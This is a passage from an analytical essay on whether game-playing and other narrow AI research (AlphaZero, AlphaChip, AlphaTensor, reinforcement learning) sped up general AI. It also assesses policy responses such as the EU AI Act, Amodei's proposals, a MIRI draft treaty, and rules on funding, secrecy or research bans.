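In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to break down the gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000 times. They removed individual improvements from small transformers and measured how much more computation the networks then needed. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the main word-by-word networks before 2017, at several sizes and extrapolated the difference in efficiency to the computing budgets of 2023. These experiments, together with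 estimates from other research, accounted for a gain of about 3,360 times. The shares below use logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% | Machine translation |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | Research on language models |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | 12% | Mostly general work on neural networks |

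On this account, nearly three quarters of the explained gain came from work on one narrow task, translation, and none from games or theorem proving. But the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, and it compares transformers with an LSTM design that leaves out later improvements. Without the transformer, researchers would have gone on improving LSTMs, so general models would have lost less than that factor.

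The transformer also shows why *u* is hard to estimate. In the team's experiments, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Researchers who test an idea at small scale, as they often do in narrow work, may miss how much it will matter at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data, which may matter more than most changes to the network. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public model designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. The experiments were small and covered only years after the transformer's invention, but they suggest that research on games contributed little to pretraining progress since 2019.

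### What reinforcement learning added

RL and long thinking are the methods that most plausibly came to language models from games and robots, but Gundlach and colleagues leave them out of their study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that RL from human feedback and RL on verifiable rewards are important changes but can't really be expressed as gains in efficiency. The estimate by Ho and colleagues includes reasoning models but counts only training compute. So when a model scores higher because it thinks for longer, the improvement looks like a better algorithm, even though it requires extra computation each time the model is used.

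Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tries to measure the step to reasoning models separately. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores, then uses it to estimate how much more compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. The estimate is that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. For two versions of Claude, the estimate is around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the Claude gain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress.

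The common scale of capability gives a similar estimate. GPT-4o and o3 are 0.74 units apart, and leading models were gaining 0.352 units a year before April 2024. At that pace, they would have taken about two years to make the same gain without reasoning training. Earlier RL research could therefore have saved roughly two years at most through models up to o3.

Research on games and robots accounts for the whole two years only if nobody would have made RL work on language models without it. That is hard to believe, because DeepSeek-R1's algorithm is close to Williams's general rule from 1992. A gain of some months seems more likely. The two-year ceiling is also an average over many benchmarks. Pretraining alone might have needed much more than two extra years to produce the same results in competition mathematics, but almost no extra time in creative writing, where Epoch AI found little benefit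 from reasoning.

The overall pace of AI progress is consistent with RL having played an important role. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began improving 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. But April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. And when Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on artificial data that had none, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

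Pretraining has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses data on 13 models to show that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. RL can't fully explain this year's progress, because pretraining loss is measured before RL starts.

### How soon others find the same idea

Historians and sociologists have collected cases in which several people made the same discovery independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in 1922. In the early 1960s Robert Merton reported on 264 that he had studied with Elinor Barber. About a fifth of the repeat discoveries came within a year of the first and another 18% within two years, but about a third came ten or more years later.

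In the illustrative case, with *n* = 2017 and *u* = 2023, the gain is zero unless others are more than six years behind. Merton's figures suggest the chance of that is between a third and three fifths, which is higher than the common belief in inevitable discoveries implies. This is probably too high for AI, because many of Merton's cases date from centuries when news travelled slowly and few people worked on any one problem. His list also contains only discoveries that people made more than once, so it can't show how long someone else would have taken to make the others, or how many people dropped a project because someone else had published first.

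The examples from game research are much closer together in time. AlphaGo Zero's training loop was a near-tie, and in November 2015, two months before the AlphaGo paper, Facebook researchers published a Go program that combined tree search with a neural network for choosing moves. Their program had no value network and was far weaker than AlphaGo. Much of the idea was already known, and DeepMind was ahead in getting it to work at the highest level.

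The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and reported in 1985 that rivals typically learned the details of a new product or process within about a year. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics after four months. Secrecy therefore probably delays other laboratories by a year or so at most, although a rival may know roughly what a method does and still need time to reproduce it.

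Spillovers between companies are also large. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated that research by American firms returned about 21% a year to the firm that paid for it and 55% to society as a whole. Firms working on similar technologies received much of the difference. Given this, it would be surprising if a decade of well-funded game research had given language model developers nothing. But rates of return don't measure how much time that research saved them.

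### Where the people and money went

Three start-ups led by AlphaGo veterans now want to build general AI. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is the most direct attempt to do so with the methods of game research. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Three of Silver's six co-founders had worked with him on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning at the company. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable had no product in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing.

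Most of these people would probably have worked on general AI anyway. Silver and four of the co-founders came from Google DeepMind, which already had that goal. Much of the money might also have gone to general AI anyway. Kahn lists Ineffable among several young companies with similar ambitions, and some of the others, such as Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, have no comparable connection with games. Silver's record in games affected which approach got the billion dollars. If learning from experience works and other laboratories would have neglected it, the money will have brought general AI sooner.

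The case that Ioannis Antonoglou's company, Reflection AI, changed anything is weaker. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open general models. Antonoglou had joined DeepMind as a founding engineer, and in the Sequoia Capital interview he describes it as the first company to truly embrace artificial general intelligence. His co-founder, Misha Laskin, had worked on Gemini. Both already worked at a laboratory that was building general AI, so founding Reflection AI mainly moved them from one such laboratory to another.

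Thore Graepel's company, Metis Reasoning, is much smaller, with a team of 12 when it launched in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). But it may be the best candidate for a large gain. Graepel thinks language models still lack AlphaGo's search, and in an interview he calls his company's system "a generalisation of AlphaGo" (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*). If he is right that the big laboratories are neglecting such ideas, *g* is late. General models are already strong enough to supply the parts his system needs, so *u* has passed, and Metis would bring the idea forward by its full lead over others.

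However original the system is, it can bring general capability sooner only if it works. Graepel told Butcher that a prototype can reason about scientific problems at PhD level and that outsiders should be able to test a more robust version within three to six months. Metis has not published independent benchmarks.

The money that followed AlphaGo's victory in 2016 is harder to trace. Within days, South Korea's government announced about $860 million for AI over five years, though *Nature* reported that it was unclear how much of this was new. In July 2017, China published a national plan for leadership in AI, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a match in China. Work on a plan of that size must have begun before the match, but the match may have raised its priority.

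Two of the laboratories that later led the field had money before AlphaGo won its famous match in March 2016. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders announced their company in December 2015. AlphaGo's victory could still have changed some investors' minds, since Antonoglou recalls that most people in 2015 and 2016 were sceptical of deep learning and expected it to be a passing fad. DeepMind's earlier work on Atari games may have helped to persuade Google to buy the company, which would make that purchase a better example of spillover through funding than anything that followed the match.

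### Chips and faster arithmetic

AlphaGo may have helped Google's AI chips early on. A Sequoia Capital interviewer remembers Antonoglou saying that the project began partly because Google needed a test customer for its TPUs, the specialized chips it now uses to train Gemini. But Google had designed the chips for its own products and would have found another test customer.

AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, has helped design later TPUs. It treats chip layout as a game in which a network places large components, such as blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid. Other software then places the small ones. The reward is higher when the estimated wiring is shorter and less crowded. AlphaChip learns with PPO and does not use tree search, so it is less closely related to AlphaGo than one might guess from its name. Its developers reported that in under six hours it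 produced layouts that matched or beat those that took engineers months.

Other specialists dispute this. In 2023, a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, found that commercial software and simulated annealing, an optimization method from the 1980s, usually did better. Igor Markov, who works for a company that sells chip design software, also criticized the paper's methods and comparisons. AlphaChip's developers replied that Kahng's team had skipped the pretraining on earlier layouts and used far less computation. *Nature* reviewed the paper, let it stand, and published an addendum in 2024.

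The dispute over AlphaChip makes little difference to the timing of general AI. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs, and that the wiring in one of them was about 6% shorter than in layouts by human experts. Even if both claims are correct, engineers without AlphaChip would have produced a slightly worse chip, or the same chip somewhat later. Many of the leading general models were trained on Nvidia chips, which were designed without AlphaChip.

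AlphaTensor (2022) is based directly on AlphaZero. It searches for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. It treats the search as a game in which each move adds one multiplication to the procedure, and the goal is to finish in as few moves as possible. For 4×4 matrices, it found a procedure with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the previous record. That procedure works only in arithmetic with the numbers 0 and 1, so it is no use for training language models. But DeepMind also used AlphaTensor to find procedures that run fast on particular chips, and some multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual method.

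One can convert such a gain into time saved. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. If algorithms also improve by a factor of 6 each year, effective compute grows by a factor of about 25. A 20% speed-up in all of a model's training would then save log 1.2 / log 25 of a year, or about three weeks.

The savings in practice have been smaller. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important matrix operation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the same calculation, that saves about a day. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so much of that saving came from general AI.

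## Whether rules on AI systems can reach the research behind them

Rules about access to AI usually depend on what a finished system can do. AlphaZero would rightly pass any sensible rule of this kind, but the rule wouldn't restrict its training loop. A rule can affect the loop only if it applies to training, publication or the choice of research topic, which existing law mostly doesn't regulate.

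### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 to make this definition easier to apply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model meets the test if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² and made the test a legal presumption. In the final version, passing the test is only an indication that a model is general-purpose.

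The guidelines also exclude narrow models that exceed the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes their example of a model that used more than 10²³ operations and produces text, but does not count as general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. Weather models are also likely to fall outside the definition, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

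AlphaZero meets neither condition of the test, because it produces moves instead of language and its training used fewer than 10²³ operations. Each of the 5,000 chips that generated its games could perform at most 92 trillion operations per second, so 34 hours of training on Go took no more than about 6 × 10²² operations. AlphaProof is a closer case, because it writes text in Lean and started from a language model, but the transcription example suggests it would also be outside the definition.

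Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act exempts systems and models that developers build and put into service only for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before a company puts it on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The EU amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but kept both exemptions. Legislators explained in a recital that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

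The Act does impose one duty before a model is released. Providers of the most powerful general models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must notify the Commission, and Orrick points out that they may have to do so before training is complete. But this duty still depends on there being a model, so a laboratory that publishes a new training method has no duties under the Act, however much the method later improves general models.

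### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for stricter rules for the leading companies. He outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in laboratories, speed limits on AI that helps to build its successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. Governments could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

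None of this would affect a university group working on chess. Embedded evaluators come closest to reaching the research, because Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's. An evaluator at Google DeepMind could notice engineers adapting a method from a theorem prover to Gemini, but would still need a standard for deciding whether the adaptation mattered.

Anthropic's own slowdown has a similar gap. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but smaller-scale research continues, and many training methods begin in small experiments. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, six weeks of progress across the field is equivalent to about 23% more training compute. When pretraining starts, Anthropic can use whatever part of that progress it has discovered or read about.

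Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning (RL), pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects. This measure does affect research, because those employees will develop fewer new training methods regardless of the next model's schedule.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Someone who holds these views has little reason to restrict small-scale research, and even less to restrict research on games.

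### A draft treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has drafted rules that cover research directly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

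The draft sets three levels for new training runs:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², they need no approval.

The definition of training includes self-play, so these limits could have stopped AlphaZero. If its chips ran at a third of their maximum speed, its Go training used about 2 × 10²² operations and would have needed approval. Its self-play loop was new in 2017, so it would probably not have been on the list. The treaty's technical body could have made an exception, as it may for medical technology or self-driving cars. Without one, AlphaZero would have been denied approval because of its training method, even though the finished program was harmless.

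However, researchers could easily stay below the limit. Jones's Hex experiments with AlphaZero's method, for example, used far less than 10²² operations. Researchers can show that a new method works by testing it on a small board, without any inspector hearing about it. Limits on computation can't prevent this, so Scher and colleagues also restrict research.

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence. This includes training methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train. The article permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The technical body would classify restricted research as controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited, which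 nobody may fund, teach or publish.

This rule does address spillover, because it depends on what the research adds to general AI. But officials would have to know that in advance, which is difficult. The authors justify restricting research partly by citing the transformer, which by one estimate cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Yet in early 2017, the transformer project would have looked like work on translation, a specific application of the kind the draft encourages.

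Under the draft, governments would also set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. Such a channel could have contained the transformer only if the translation team had recognized its importance for general models before publishing it.

The draft is also unclear about smaller improvements. The article covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed, but in their notes Scher and colleagues write that the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". The chess study by Shen and colleagues, which examined how to divide computation between pretraining and RL, would probably be legal under the article but restricted under the notes.

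### A checklist for capabilities externalities

Researchers also need a way to judge a project before anyone knows its results. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, provide a questionnaire for a related problem, which is that safety researchers sometimes improve a measure of safety by making a model more capable in general. They call this side effect a capabilities externality. For example, training a model on people's preferences can make it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring the effect on both safety and general capability, and favour work that improves safety with little effect on capability.

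Six of their questions concern this balance. Two of them compare the gain in general capability with the gain in safety, but a chess program or a weather model doesn't aim to improve safety. The table below therefore replaces safety with the project's intended benefit and applies the questions to AlphaZero, to a model that learns from past weather to forecast the coming days, and to the chess scaling study.

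| Question | AlphaZero | Weather model | Chess scaling study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the direct benefit larger than the likely gain in general capability? | Doubtful; the direct benefit is better play in three games | Yes | No; its purpose is to improve the training of general models |
| How could it speed up general AI? | Developers reuse its training loop | Developers reuse a new network design, if it has one | Developers divide computation better between pretraining and RL |
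| Does it advance tasks that AI capabilities researchers usually study? | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Does it help with general goals, such as prediction, planning or efficiency? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In people, does general ability strongly predict the skill? | No; the link with chess is modest | Unclear | No for chess; yes for reasoning |
| Does the benefit come from advancing AI more generally? | Largely | Only if it needs new methods | Yes |

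The standard also changes when a project's benefit is something other than safety. A safety project that makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner may defeat its own purpose, so it is reasonable to ask safety researchers to avoid spillover. Better weather forecasts, however, are still worth having if the work slightly helps general AI. Someone has to decide how much spillover the forecasts justify, and the questionnaire includes no method for doing so.

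The weather model differs most from the other two projects. It has a large direct benefit, and a team that trains a standard network on better observations gives developers of general models little that is new. If the team invents a new network design, the project becomes more like AlphaZero, even though the finished weather model is just as harmless.

The answer to the question about general goals is yes for all three projects, and would be for nearly any work in machine learning. Hendrycks and Mazeika's full list includes classification, state estimation, optimization and data compression. A weather model estimates the state of the atmosphere and predicts how it will change, so anyone who reads the list literally has to answer yes. But Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive.

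The question about human ability doesn't suit narrow systems. A person's skill at something that depends on general intelligence is some evidence of that intelligence, but AlphaZero's skill at chess is not. The paper's suggested measurements are more useful. One indicator of general capability it lists is scores in Atari games, and by that measure MuZero was a large advance. No MuZero network became a general model, but success on dozens of different games is good evidence that the method can be applied to other problems.

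Two of the completed examples show how much the answers depend on who fills in the form. One is for a set of text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally. To run their experiments, the researchers also sped up language model text generation in a widely used software library. Hendrycks and Mazeika left the box for general goals empty because the speedup was a minor part of the work and other tools already offered similar ones. That argument is sensible because it considers what developers would have had anyway.

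The other example covers adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that other researchers had used it to improve language models, but they left the boxes empty partly because that work was not in the paper. The same reasoning, applied to narrow research, would make the questionnaire miss most spillover, since spillover usually happens when other people reuse a method. Under it, AlphaZero's developers could have ignored every later use of their loop in language models.

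The questionnaire also needs questions about how soon others would make the same discovery and whether general models can already use it. Developers couldn't yet apply AlphaZero's loop to language models when it appeared, but they could use the chess study's findings immediately. A modest result like the chess study's could bring general AI forward more than AlphaZero did, unless the largest laboratories already knew it.

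### Leaving narrow research alone

A government could restrict general models and leave research on narrow systems unrestricted. People would keep all the benefits of narrow tools, and officials would have no rules to enforce against the researchers who build them.

As with Aguirre's proposed cap on computation, the strongest objection is that better methods would gradually weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer who obeys a cap of 10²⁴ operations could build a model after about two years that is as capable as one that would have needed 10²⁵ when the cap began. If the computation needed fell sixfold each year, this would take about 15 months.

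But narrow research accounts for only part of that progress. A government that leaves language model research unrestricted would gain little by restricting research on chess programs, so this objection matters mainly to a government already prepared to restrict research on general models.

### Releasing the system but not the method

A group can release a useful system and keep its general method secret. For example, it could let mathematicians use a theorem prover without telling other developers how to build one. DeepMind did the reverse with AlphaZero. It published the method, which is the part that raises concerns about spillover, but not the trained networks, which only play chess, shogi and Go. Volunteers then used the paper to build a similar program, Leela Chess Zero.

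Secrecy would harm science considerably, because other researchers could not check the method or use it for their own narrow problems, such as weather forecasting or drug discovery. Safety researchers outside the company would also know less about how its systems work.

A group can release a system and keep its method secret without any new law, but Mansfield's survey suggests that the secret may last only about a year. The release also shows that the method works, which encourages others to look for it. Others may not need the method, since OpenAI reached its gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad while AlphaProof's full method was still unpublished.

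The most serious objection is that secrecy favours the largest laboratories, which can use a method like AlphaProof's in their general models while others cannot. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A secret method that saves a company three months could therefore change which company is ahead. Withholding a method would slow general AI more reliably if the group that has it builds only narrow systems, or keeps the method from its own general model teams.

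This policy does not help with projects like the chess scaling study, whose only useful product is the finding. The team could publish the finding or keep it secret, but would have nothing to release in its place.

### Funding work that uses settled methods

Governments and foundations could instead fund narrow projects that use widely available methods. A weather service could train a standard network on better data, and a hospital could do the same with medical scans. Supporters of narrow AI would get many of the tools they want, and the projects would produce few new methods that developers could use in general models.

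Funders would lose projects that can't succeed without a new method. AlphaProof, for example, needed a new kind of search for proofs that split into several parts, and its developers may not have known this when they started. If they found out partway through, a strict funder would have had to stop the project or break its own rule.

Funding conditions are easier to enforce than a ban, because a funder can reject a proposal or end a grant. Without waiting for a treaty, a funder could keep a list of accepted methods like the one Scher and colleagues propose for large training runs. But a funder controls only its own money. Google paid for most of the research behind AlphaGo and its successors, so a public agency could not have changed the direction of that research by refusing a grant.

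A rule about methods would also miss new findings, which is probably the best argument against it. Shen and colleagues used next-token prediction, fine-tuning and GRPO, all settled methods by 2026, but designed their study to improve the training of general models. A funder would have to examine what a project aims to discover as well as its methods. Even then, the funder would be paying to train people who might later join a company that builds general AI.

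### Restricting some research

A ban could stop work that the other policies leave alone, but it would also do the most damage. Scher and colleagues hope their restriction would do very little damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. Projects near the boundary would also suffer, because a legal project could become illegal halfway through. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the definition of restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for 30 days without approval.

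Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues argue that this is feasible because frontier development depends on few people. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier development. But new methods for narrow systems can come from outside these companies. The researchers who independently found AlphaZero's training loop, for example, were working on the board game Hex at University College London. Scher and colleagues also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

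Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with rules on publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They cite American precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether this kind of secrecy violates the constitutional right to free speech.

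The strongest objection to restricting research is scientific freedom. Nuclear secrecy protects information about a weapon, whereas a ban on teaching or publishing AlphaZero's training loop would suppress mathematics that has no direct harmful use, on the grounds that someone might later apply it to a general model. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could misuse a system for tracking researchers. They answer that if a company builds superintelligence first, between one and ten people might control it. This justifies restricting research on games only if that research would bring superintelligence noticeably closer, and the evidence that it would is weak.

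Voluntary restraint would avoid the constitutional problem. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. Those experiments were themselves dangerous, but researchers who work on games would have to give up harmless experiments because of what other people might do with the results. They would also have to agree on which experiments to give up.
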